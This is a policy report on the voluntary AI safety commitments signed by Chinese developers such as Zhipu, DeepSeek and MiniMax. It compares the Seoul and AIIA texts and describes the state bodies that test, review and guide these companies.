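# Chinese AI companies' safety commitments and state guidance over them

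## Which companies and state bodies are involved?

Since 2024, Chinese companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have signed two sets of voluntary promises about the safety of their most capable systems. The British and South Korean governments announced the international set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul Commitments), at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The domestic set comes from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body that works under the guidance of a government ministry. Seventeen Chinese companies signed this set, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (the AIIA Commitments), in December 2024.

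The Chinese state reviews the signatories' chatbots before launch, writes the standards for testing them and owns part of at least one of the companies. The value of the signatories' promises depends partly on their relationships with state bodies.

### Frontier models, open weights and voluntary commitments

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. "General-purpose" means that one system can write, program, translate and answer questions, whereas older AI systems did a single job, such as recognising faces. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) lists severe risks from frontier models, including attacks on critical infrastructure, help with developing dangerous pathogens, and systems that escape human control.

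A model consists mostly of its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that the developer sets during training. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send in questions over the internet can add a filter, cut off a user or withdraw the model. The developer can instead publish the weights. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose trained parameters others may download, modify and deploy, even when the training data stay secret.

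Nobody can undo the release of an open-weight model, because every download is a complete working copy. The developer can delete the files from its own site but not from other people's machines, and anyone with a copy can retrain it to remove the safeguards. Developers therefore have to fulfil their safety commitments for such a model before release, because a promise to withdraw it afterwards means very little.

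The open release of AI models matters a good deal in China, where many of the leading developers of open models are based. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has defended the practice against the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who warns that publishing ever stronger models could end in catastrophe. According to Singer and colleagues, Fu granted that open models may be easier to misuse but replied that their transparency helps people find problems. Both points can be true, though finding a flaw in a published model does not fix the copies already in circulation.

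A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it. *AI Safety in China #19*, a 2025 newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, describes both the Seoul and AIIA Commitments as "inherently limited by their voluntary nature". A signatory can still face softer pressure to keep its word, from concern for its reputation, its customers, the conduct of other signatories and, in China, what officials think of it.

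### The developers

Ten companies appear repeatedly in this report. Zhipu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and 01.AI are start-ups whose business is mostly or entirely AI models. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and Huawei are large groups that made their money in other businesses before they built models.

Zhipu, which goes by Z.ai abroad, makes the GLM series of models. In June, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* that GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul Commitments at the time of the summit. MiniMax and 01.AI signed around the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

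DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, an open model for step-by-step reasoning that shook stock markets worldwide. In the following weeks, China's leaders invited its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, to meetings with Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping. DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised more than $7 billion and Liang invested enough to keep control (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). State-backed institutions joined a later round of nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

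Moonshot, a Beijing company, makes the Kimi models. In July 2026 it launched Kimi K3, which Fortune's *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (2026) called the largest open-source model ever released. (Journalists often call a model "open-source" when only its weights are public.) DIGITIMES's *Beijing's AI 'golden circle' draws Moonshot, Z.ai, US$14B in funding* (2026) places Moonshot and Zhipu in a group of firms close to China's political centre, with ready access to capital and policy support. MiniMax competes with Zhipu for the same investors. According to Li's *Z.ai widens lead over MiniMax* (2026), those investors were asking by mid-2026 which of the two could turn its spending on models into lasting revenue. 01.AI is investor Kai-Fu Lee's start-up.

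Among the large groups, Alibaba runs online marketplaces and cloud computing and makes the Qwen models. Tencent owns the messaging service WeChat and a large games business. ByteDance created TikTok, and Baidu runs China's best-known search engine. Huawei makes telecoms equipment, phones and the Ascend chips on which other developers run their models. Zhipu, a rival of Huawei, trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Ascend chips.

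Start-ups and groups are not fully separate. Tencent builds its own models and has also invested in DeepSeek. Company records list it among the investors in DeepSeek's latest round, alongside the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. The distinction still matters for safety commitments, because a group can hold back a model for three months and rely on its other income, while a start-up with investors to satisfy may lose most of a year's advantage from the same delay.

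The list of companies is still changing. Exhibitors at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), held annually in Shanghai, showed more than 100 models in 2025 and far fewer in 2026, which Graylin and colleagues read as consolidation. Yet three big companies from other parts of the technology industry have since started building their own large language models. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* likens them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash. An agreement with only the current ten companies would not cover these three.

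### The state bodies and how they connect

Six bodies with a direct part in the matter, and one economic planner, make up the official side.

| Body | Where it sits | What it does for or to AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Central government | Promotes and regulates industry |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Research institute under MIIT | Tests models, advises on policy |
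| AIIA | Industry alliance with CAICT as secretariat | Issued the AIIA Commitments |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Central government | Reviews public AI services before launch |
| TC260 | Committee of the national standards body | Writes standards for safety tests |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Central government | Plans the economy |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Network of eight institutions | Speaks for China abroad on AI safety |

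CAICT connects MIIT with the companies. Its experts publish articles that set out the ministry's view of current questions, and they contribute to policy and legislation, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024), a survey of Chinese institutions. CAICT has also tested AI systems since 2018. By March 2024 it had evaluated more than 60 models from over 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu, Zhipu and MiniMax. Several experts told Elmgren and Guest that companies take part largely for commercial reasons, since a good score helps sell the product.

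AIIA is a very broad industry association by membership, but its agenda comes largely from MIIT and CAICT. Concordia AI describes it as an industry body that works closely with CAICT, while Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, call it a part of CAICT. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, covers the alliance's February 2026 meeting in *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026*. It reports that an MIIT official opened with four priorities for the sector, one of which included stronger self-regulation by industry, and that CAICT's president then set out the alliance's tasks for the year. It also reports that a former MIIT vice minister chairs the alliance's strategic committee. AIIA had 1,439 member organisations by the time of the meeting, so the 17 signatories of December 2024 would make up little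 more than one per cent of it.

The CAC belongs to a different branch of government. It began as the office for controlling online content and grew into China's main AI regulator. A company that wants to offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public must first test it for safety and submit it to the CAC, a procedure known as filing. Elmgren and Guest expect that the CAC would decide if China ever blocked a model because it could copy itself or help to make a biological weapon.

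The National Cybersecurity Standardization Technical Committee 260 (TC260) specifies what those tests must cover. It formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, which answers to the market regulator, not to the CAC, although the CAC bases its reviews on TC260's standards. Companies and institutes help to write the standards. More than 200 organisations sent people to a meeting of TC260's AI safety group in May 2026, where they discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

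Companies made the AIIA Commitments through MIIT's institute and its alliance, but a different body, the CAC, has the power to keep a chatbot off the market.

The NDRC is less directly involved. It plans the economy and does not license models, but its statements are influential because its reach extends across ministries. According to Concordia AI, the NDRC's March 2025 work report mentioned building safety and ethics into AI research for the first time, and announced a new venture fund for emerging technologies, including AI. The NDRC also has some connection to the newest body on the list, though it has not yet been explained.

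### CnAISDA, a network that faces outward

In late 2023 Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, government offices that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Other countries followed, and in November 2024 ten founding members, not including China, met as an international network. China's counterpart, CnAISDA, appeared three months later at the Paris summit.

The association is a coalition of eight existing institutions. Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences are academic institutions. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute are state-backed laboratories. CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development are both under MIIT. None of the ten companies is a member. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety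 institute?* (2025) found no clear sign that the association is a formal government office, though all its members are subject to state supervision. An NDRC official has since publicly confirmed that the government backs it.

The British institute started with £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff. When Elmgren and colleagues looked at CnAISDA again in October 2025, it had no dedicated staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Its address and telephone number are Tsinghua's. Its name puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese.

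CnAISDA's role is to talk to foreigners. In July 2026 it brought more than 70 Chinese and international participants, including embassy officials, to a closed workshop in Shanghai on testing frontier models. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, 2026), an account of the event, describes the association as "representing China" in exchanges with other countries' safety institutes.

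CnAISDA has no staff of its own, but its members do testing themselves. Graylin and colleagues argue that foreigners were wrong to keep asking for a single Chinese safety institute, because China is spreading the work across a network of specialised bodies. They rate the Shanghai AI Laboratory as perhaps the most capable tester in the country, but found little public evidence that it has legal authority to inspect models from Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu or Baidu before release. A foreign government can therefore discuss frontier risks with CnAISDA without reaching anyone who can make commitments on those companies' behalf or inspect what they do.

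### One word for safety and security

Both sets of commitments have "safety" in their English titles. The Chinese word is *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security. The usual Chinese terms for "national security" and "cybersecurity" end with it.

The Communist Party often says that China must ensure AI is "*anquan*, reliable and controllable". *Anquan* can be translated as either "safe" or "secure". An English-speaking engineer who reads "safe" will think of a model that behaves as intended and that its operators can switch off. Elmgren and Guest, drawing on the China scholar Matt Sheehan, report that the Party has historically used the phrase mainly in the "secure" sense, to mean protecting the nation and keeping the technology under China's own control.

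Safety tests are similarly broad. CAICT and AIIA built a safety benchmark of 400,000 questions in Chinese. Some categories test for "anti-human inclinations" in a model's answers, which is close to what a foreign safety researcher might worry about. Others test for politically sensitive content. A company that promises *anquan* testing could keep its promise by testing mostly for politically sensitive content. At a 2026 conference, people close to the regulators told Graylin that the working definition is still security and control of information, although his co-author Triolo left the conference thinking that the meaning had begun to widen.

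The value of a safety commitment depends on who makes it as well as on its wording. Zhipu signed the Seoul Commitments alongside foreign developers, at an event hosted by foreign governments. It signed the AIIA Commitments with an alliance run by a ministry's institute, which then asked the signatories to report on what they had done. A foreign company or government seeking an agreement on frontier models would want a counterpart that can enter the agreement, carry it out, show evidence of compliance and keep to it without the state's permission. If Zhipu or DeepSeek can do this, its signature is valuable in itself, but if the state can overrule the company at any point, the commitment lasts only as long as officials allow.

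## What did Zhipu and other Chinese companies promise at Seoul?

In May 2024, Zhipu promised to publish a safety framework and to hold back any model whose risks it could not keep within the limits it had set. A safety framework sets out the severe risks a developer tests for, the levels of risk it considers intolerable and what it will do if a model reaches them. MiniMax and 01.AI made the same promises in February 2025. The latest evidence shows no published framework from any of the three.

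### The text of the commitments

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, reproduces the full text of the commitments. The text has a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs and a few definitions.

In the opening paragraph, signatories promise to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment covers what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it and how well the safeguards work. Signatories should also consider the results of outside tests, including tests by their home governments.

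The companies also promised to set thresholds, on which most of their other promises depend. Each company decides when a severe risk becomes intolerable, explains its choice with specific examples, and monitors how close its models are to reaching that point. The text sets no thresholds itself, but some companies have published frameworks that do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In that comparison, a model reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's policy is not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk.

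A signatory must also explain how it will keep risks below its thresholds, for instance by changing how the model behaves or by protecting unreleased weights from theft. Zhipu publishes the weights of many of its models, and protection against theft no longer helps once a model's weights are public.

The strongest promise is in the fourth paragraph. If safeguards cannot keep the risks below the thresholds, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This covers training as well as release, so a company might have to abandon a model on which it had already spent a great deal. But the company itself sets the thresholds and judges whether the remaining risk exceeds them.

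In the remaining paragraphs, the company promises to keep investing in better risk assessment, assign staff and "sufficient resources" to the work, and review its internal rules. It also promises to report publicly on how it is carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets more than the public benefit justifies. It will explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its models.

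The preamble also lists good practices, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and public reporting of a model's capabilities and limits.

The Seoul commitments define frontier AI as only those models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. This matters particularly for Chinese companies, because a developer some way behind the leaders could argue that it has no frontier model and therefore no obligations under the commitments. Zhipu would struggle to argue this after the success of GLM-5.2.

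The commitments also give a role to "home governments", meaning the governments of the countries where companies have their headquarters. Companies should consider their home government's test results, set thresholds with its input and share details with it that they keep from the public, each "as appropriate". Zhipu's home government is China's, so a foreign government could not assume that Zhipu had chosen its thresholds alone, and Chinese officials might see evidence that foreigners would not. The same is true of American companies and the US government. However, the text does not require a company to get its government's permission before it signs or before it stops work on a model.

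### Which promises outsiders can check

Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a framework and whether it met the deadline. They can read the framework for thresholds, examples and a procedure for a breach. They can also compare versions, because a signatory must publish its reasons for changing its approach.

Most of the conduct the framework describes takes place inside the company, so outsiders cannot tell whether staff tested a model during training, how close it came to a threshold or whether the safety team had enough people. The promise to abandon a dangerous model is especially hard to verify because the public may never learn that an abandoned model existed.

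Open-weight models are a partial exception, because researchers can download and test Zhipu's published models without asking the company. But if they found that a model gave useful help with a cyberattack, they still could not say whether Zhipu had broken its commitment, because the company has not published how much help it considers intolerable.

Publication also lets outsiders see when a company weakens its commitments. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the non-profit Future of Life Institute has experts grade AI companies on safety, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Critics could point to the change because the earlier pledges were public. Zhipu could weaken its internal rules without anyone outside the company noticing.

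### How Zhipu came to sign

The UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), issued on 21 May, the summit's opening day, lists 16 signatories. Nine were American, and the rest came from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. Zhipu was the only Chinese company, and the press release mentions it before any of the better-known American ones.

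According to Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, the organisers approached other Chinese companies before the summit because they had concluded that the commitments needed support from the world's second AI power. Singer adds that the companies' absence did not necessarily mean a lack of interest, but he does not name them or explain why they stayed out. They may have disliked the terms, run out of time or lacked official approval. A lack of approval would reveal a good deal about their independence from the state, but there is no public evidence for any of the three explanations.

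Zhipu's reasons for making its commitments are not very clear. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, said in the British press release that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, could transform people's lives and that developers had a "crucial responsibility" to make it safe. He called for strong safety measures to align AI systems with human values. His statement did not mention thresholds, a framework or when Zhipu would stop work on a model.

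Yi Zeng, director of the Center for Long-term AI in China, also welcomed the commitments, but wanted thresholds that would work across companies and countries. The Seoul text lets each company set its own, so two signatories could test identical models and reach opposite decisions about release.

China's government took part in the summit separately from Zhipu. *Big AI companies sign safety pledge* (2024) reports that Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, confirmed that China would be represented at the second day's meetings. But China did not join the summit's statement on AI safety institutes. In that statement, ten countries and the European Union agreed to launch an international network for the science of AI safety, according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2024* (2024).

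Zhipu signed an international safety commitment at the Seoul summit, but the Chinese government did not join a closely related agreement there. This is some evidence that a Chinese developer can make such a commitment without a matching one from the state. It is weaker evidence that Zhipu acted independently of the state, because there is no public record of whether it consulted officials first.

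### MiniMax and 01.AI

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are the three Chinese companies among the 20 signatories of the Seoul Commitments. People often describe Zhipu as the only one, which was correct until 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, reported that day that MiniMax and 01.AI had joined, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic. The UK government's official page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that organisations were added on the same date. METR also counts four additions to the original 16.

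A reader could easily conclude from two sources that Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory. AGORA's copy of the text dates from September 2024, so it lists only the first 16 signatories. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published a table in November 2025 that covers only three Chinese companies. It marks Zhipu as having signed, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba, and leaves out MiniMax and 01.AI, which also signed.

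Little is known about why the two companies joined. MLex gave no reason, and the British technology ministry did not respond to its requests for comment. The timing suggests a link to the Paris summit, which began three days later. Singer had argued in late January that more Chinese signatures in Paris could help build international consensus within the industry.

01.AI had also made similar promises at home. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)*, a translation of the domestic commitments of December 2024, lists it among the first signatories. 01.AI had already accepted red-teaming and public reporting under a ministry-backed scheme, so it may have seen little political risk in accepting them again under a foreign one. This is a guess, and it doesn't account for the main duty Seoul added, which was to define intolerable risks and stop if it reached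 them.

### The Paris deadline

All signatories were to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. The commitments set no later deadline for companies that joined late, so MiniMax and 01.AI had only days to publish theirs after signing. Even if they deserved extra time, they have now had well over a year to publish.

No body enforces the deadline, and the text does not say who should receive the frameworks or judge whether they are adequate. Donelan said at the time of the summit that it was too early to consider legislation. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments in the British press release but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. The official page records no change to the list since February 2025, so no company has been removed for missing the deadline.

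According to METR (2025), twelve companies had published frameworks by March 2025, none of them Chinese. METR's December 2025 edition lists the same twelve. They include Nvidia and Magic, which joined the commitments on the same day as the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI, so a late start does not explain the Chinese companies' absence. But five signatories from other countries are also missing: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. In October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues described compliance as patchy worldwide and found that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments.

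Zhipu has given two different answers about whether it has published a safety framework. In a survey that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published in July 2025, Zhipu described its framework as published, with implementation in progress. The institute repeated this in its November table. In the survey for the 2026 index, Zhipu chose the answer that it had not yet published an official framework. The institute, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, also concluded that there was none.

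The later answer is much more credible because it is an admission against the company's interest, and METR found no framework from Zhipu before or after the 2025 survey. Zhipu may have been counting internal rules in 2025, or whoever filled in the form may have made a mistake. Either way, the 2025 answer is not reliable evidence that Zhipu met the deadline.

Zhipu may still have internal limits. In the 2025 survey, it reported a written policy of notifying a regulator if tests showed that a model exceeded the company's threshold for unacceptable risk, even if it never released the model. OpenAI and xAI answered that they had no such policy. If Zhipu's answer is accurate, Chinese officials would learn of a dangerous model while the public and foreign governments might not. That would fit the Seoul text's provision for sharing sensitive details with home governments, but Zhipu would still have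 a duty to publish the thresholds themselves. After the error about the framework, this answer also needs confirmation.

A cautious decision about one model does not replace a framework either. In August 2026, Zhipu gave safety as its reason for delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who believed no Chinese developer had publicly done this before. A framework would let outsiders know in advance which test results would lead Zhipu to delay the next model.

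There is less evidence on MiniMax and 01.AI than on Zhipu, and it is older. Neither appears in METR's December 2025 list, and the Future of Life Institute does not grade either company. There is no sign that either has published a framework since, but nobody seems to have checked them as closely as Zhipu.

MiniMax does publish other documents about its models. AIAL's *Minimax M3* (2026), an evaluation by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, examines the company's public summary of the training data for its M3 model. MiniMax last updated that summary in July 2026. European Union law requires such summaries from companies that offer general-purpose models there, whereas MiniMax's promise of a safety framework was voluntary.

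## What do the Chinese industry commitments of December 2024 require?

A company that signs the AIIA Commitments promises to set up a safety team, test its models before release, protect its data and servers, tell the public what its models can and cannot do, and study newer risks. Unlike a signatory of the Seoul Commitments, it does not promise to hold back or abandon a model that proves too dangerous. Most of the Chinese companies that signed the AIIA Commitments, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have not signed the Seoul Commitments.

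### Who wrote the commitments and who signed them

According to CAICT's own report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), the institute drafted the commitments and issued them through AIIA in December 2024. The companies therefore signed a text that came from a ministry's institute. They may have had a say in the wording, but there is no public record of what any of them asked for or refused.

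The English text of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) ends with a list of the first 17 signatories. Nine of the ten main developers are on it: Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, 01.AI and ByteDance, which signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. The text lists DeepSeek as "DeepQuest" and MiniMax under its registered name, Shanghai Xiyu Technology.

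Of the other eight, Ant Group runs the payment service Alipay, and 360 sells security software. iFlytek is best known for speech recognition, SenseTime and Megvii for image recognition, and Fourth Paradigm for AI software for businesses. The last two are China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom, both state-owned.

Moonshot is the only main developer not on the list. It may have signed since, as CAICT counted 22 signatories in January 2026 but did not name the five new ones.

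Of the original signatories, only Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have also made safety commitments outside China. A foreign government that wanted to hold DeepSeek or Alibaba to a commitment on frontier safety would therefore have to rely on the wording of the AIIA text.

### The six commitments

Under the first commitment, a company names someone to lead on AI safety, sets up a specialised team to assess risks, and manages those risks from development to deployment. It also sets its own "realistic safety risk baselines" and takes "appropriate" safety measures when it releases a model openly.

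The commitments do not give the head of safety the power to block a release, which could be a problem in a large group. According to CAICT's report, AI safety usually sits inside one business department, while the systems it has to oversee involve research, IT and legal staff elsewhere in the company, and a small department struggles to get a large organisation to act.

The short promise on open models has no equivalent in the Seoul Commitments. Singer points out that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies are especially competitive in open models. The text does not define "appropriate", so a developer could claim to have taken an appropriate measure by removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse more requests or simply printing a warning in the licence. CAICT concedes that simple back-end safeguards are hard to apply to open-source models.

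Signatories promise to have specialists red-team each model before releasing or updating it. For large models, they promise to prioritize testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. These priorities do not include biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control, so a company could meet the commitment mainly by testing whether its model gives sound medical or legal advice.

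The commitments do not specify which tests companies should use. CAICT and AIIA offer their own safety benchmark, which had grown to more than a million test items by January 2026. CAICT sorts the items under red lines, data security and social ethics. A 2025 revision has five parts, including one on frontier risks, so CAICT's view of what a safety test should cover has broadened somewhat since the companies signed.

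The third commitment covers data. Companies promise to look for data poisoning, in which someone plants false or malicious material in the training data. They also promise to encrypt the data they handle in operation, to control who can see business secrets, private information and files users upload, and to keep the model from revealing such material to unauthorized people.

The fourth commitment requires companies to monitor and protect the hardware and software that run their AI systems. They must also carry out regular penetration tests, in which authorized testers try to break in, and prepare emergency plans that assign responsibilities.

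These duties cover only the company's own systems. DeepSeek cannot protect the servers of everyone who has downloaded its model. For example, CAICT's report describes a weakness in Ollama, a tool for running DeepSeek's models on one's own machine. By default, Ollama leaves a network port open and requires no password, so a stranger can steal data or feed the system false information.

Under the transparency commitment, companies promise to disclose their safety measures and to explain each model's capabilities, suitable uses and limits. They can inform the public about risks "through model documentation, service agreements, or others". The commitment sets no deadline or required format, and a company could meet part of it with a paragraph in its terms of service.

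The sixth commitment deals with frontier research, and comes closest to the risks that worry foreign safety researchers. Signatories promise to assess new uses of AI for bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements". The examples are agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines). Companies also promise to share their findings with the public, but they do not commit to act on them.

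### Why a risk baseline is not a promise to stop

The Chinese commitments overlap heavily with the Seoul Commitments. Singer found similar and sometimes identical wording on red-teaming, transparency and safety teams, and thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. The most important difference is what a company must do when a model turns out to be dangerous.

According to the UK government, Seoul signatories promised not to build or release a model whose risks they could not reduce far enough. The closest wording in the AIIA Commitments is that companies will "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines". Under the AIIA text, a company must have a baseline and a process for identifying and reducing risks, but it does not promise to stop development or deployment, or take any other specific action, if that process fails.

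Suppose a new model gives substantial help with cyberattacks in tests, and no safeguard reliably prevents this. A Seoul signatory that had set its threshold at that level would have to withhold the model. A company bound only by the AIIA Commitments could publish the model with a warning, or decide that its baseline had been unrealistic and lower it, without clearly breaking its promise in either case.

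The Chinese wording gives companies even more latitude. In the July 2025 version, whose English text is almost the same on this point, "realistic" translates a phrase that means "in line with actual needs" (符合实际需求). A company could easily count keeping up with its competitors among its actual needs.

CAICT knows about rules that block a model's release. Its report advises developers to decide how much frontier risk they will accept, and gives OpenAI's framework as an example. CAICT summarizes that framework as allowing OpenAI to deploy only models rated medium risk or lower. The same passage cites a Chinese company, Alibaba, as an example of setting red lines, but Alibaba's red lines concern personal information, content, model safety and intellectual property. Elsewhere, the report's one-sentence summary of the Seoul Commitments mentions testing before release but not the promise to halt.

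Singer suggests an economic reason for leaving out red lines. China wants AI to boost growth, and the government wanted to show after its earlier crackdown on technology companies that it was embracing AI rather than over-regulating it. This is plausible, but CAICT has not explained the omission.

| Subject | Seoul Commitments | AIIA Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | The company decides when a severe risk becomes intolerable and explains its choice | The company sets "realistic" risk baselines and need not explain them |
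| Promise to halt | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds | None |
| Open-source safeguards | None specific to open models | "Appropriate" measures, left undefined |
| Data and infrastructure | Protection of unreleased weights | Checks for poisoned data, encryption, access controls, penetration tests and emergency plans |
| Public disclosure | A safety framework by February 2025, and reports on progress | Safety measures, capabilities, limits and risks, with no deadline |
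| Oversight | An explanation of how outsiders, "if at all", take part in assessing models | "Oversight of all stakeholders", with no named inspector |

The AIIA Commitments are more detailed than the Seoul commitments on data and infrastructure. Their measures in these areas protect a company and its users from attackers, but do little to protect the public from a dangerous model that the company chooses to release.

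Oversight is weak in both texts, though the AIIA Commitments, unlike the Seoul commitments, have an organisation to follow up on them. CAICT runs a website where companies describe how they are keeping their promises. Its report also proposes third-party tests to check these descriptions. If CAICT runs the tests itself, the state institute that wrote the commitments will also be the main body checking whether companies keep them.

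### The July 2025 version

CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, presented a revised text on 26 July 2025 at a session CnAISDA hosted at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Center for Information Industry Development joined him in launching it. The text is CnAISDA's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), or the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework. The English title now translates *anquan* as both "security" and "safety".

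The first five commitments are almost unchanged. Under the new seventh commitment, on international cooperation, companies should take part in global discussions of AI safety and share their experience of identifying, assessing and reducing risks. They should also educate the public and train people in AI skills, so that fewer are left behind.

This commitment would give a Chinese developer a reason, and perhaps some political cover, to accept an invitation from a foreign company or safety institute. But a company could fulfil it by sending speakers to conferences, because it does not oblige developers to share test results, agree on common thresholds or let foreigners examine a model.

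CAICT also rewrote the sixth commitment to deal with misuse. Companies should now assess how people might abuse AI in frontier fields and "prevent potential risks of their abuse in high-risk scenarios". The original covered only research on new risks, so the duty to prevent harm is new. The text does not name any high-risk scenarios, so a company might think of financial fraud rather than biological weapons or attacks on power grids.

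In a 2025 article on Chinese AI safety, Elmgren, Singer and Guest found that this version put slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks. That is correct for misuse, but the new text no longer mentions agents, embodied intelligence or "uncontrollable elements", so it covers systems that people cannot control less fully than the original did. CAICT has not explained why these terms were cut.

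The English and Chinese versions also differ slightly. The English preamble says that self-discipline helps to gain the trust of "the international community", while the Chinese refers only to the trust of society. The seventh commitment calls on companies to help close the gap in access to AI, which only the English version describes as "global". The English seems written for foreign readers, which fits CnAISDA's role of representing China abroad.

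### Did DeepSeek miss a second round of signing?

In the same article, Elmgren and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek and some others were "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". If so, DeepSeek, China's best-known AI start-up, signed in December 2024 but declined to sign a slightly stronger text seven months later. A reader commented under the article that there had been no second round, and that the July document was a plan for future work, so companies had not signed it yet.

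There is no evidence of a public signing of the framework from which DeepSeek could have been absent, though some companies may have endorsed it in private. The framework's preamble describes it as an initiative of CnAISDA's members, which include none of the developers. Neither the framework nor CAICT's announcement of it lists any companies. CAICT's January 2026 report gives the number of signatories for the December 2024 commitments but not for the framework, which it mentions separately.

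The document is a list of seven promises, not a work plan. The promises take the same form as the original six, and the preamble describes them as a "code of conduct". CAICT set out plans for future work in its announcement, saying it would work with "signatory companies" (签署企业) to put the framework into practice through disclosure and testing.

CAICT does not say which companies it means. They are probably the ones that signed the original commitments, in which case CAICT is treating their signatures as agreement to a new text. Its announcement also presents the framework as a sign of Chinese industry's determination to cooperate with the rest of the world, but no company has publicly accepted the additions on misuse and international cooperation. The original signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have publicly agreed only to the December 2024 text.

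### How pledges relate to regulation

Chinese industry pledges can turn into law. According to Singer, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 and drew up an Industry Self-Discipline Joint Pledge. This work became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms (which choose the posts and videos people see online) and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI).

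Singer does not show which parts of the pledge reached the rules, so it is unclear how much officials took from it. They may have used it to test ideas they already intended to make compulsory. Either way, the episode gives companies a reason to take the AIIA Commitments seriously, because a voluntary promise to red-team models could later become a legal duty. The lack of a promise to halt also matters more, because officials who used the AIIA text as a draft for regulation would have to add such a rule themselves.

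With AI agents, the state's guidance came before the main industry pledge. In May 2026, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued guidelines on the use and development of agents, as the World Internet Conference (2026) reported. The guidelines included a call for stronger industry self-discipline. On 4 November, CAICT and 19 other organisations released a Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development at the conference's annual summit in Wuzhen. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026), a news report relaying CAICT's announcement, describes the convention as a way of carrying out that call.

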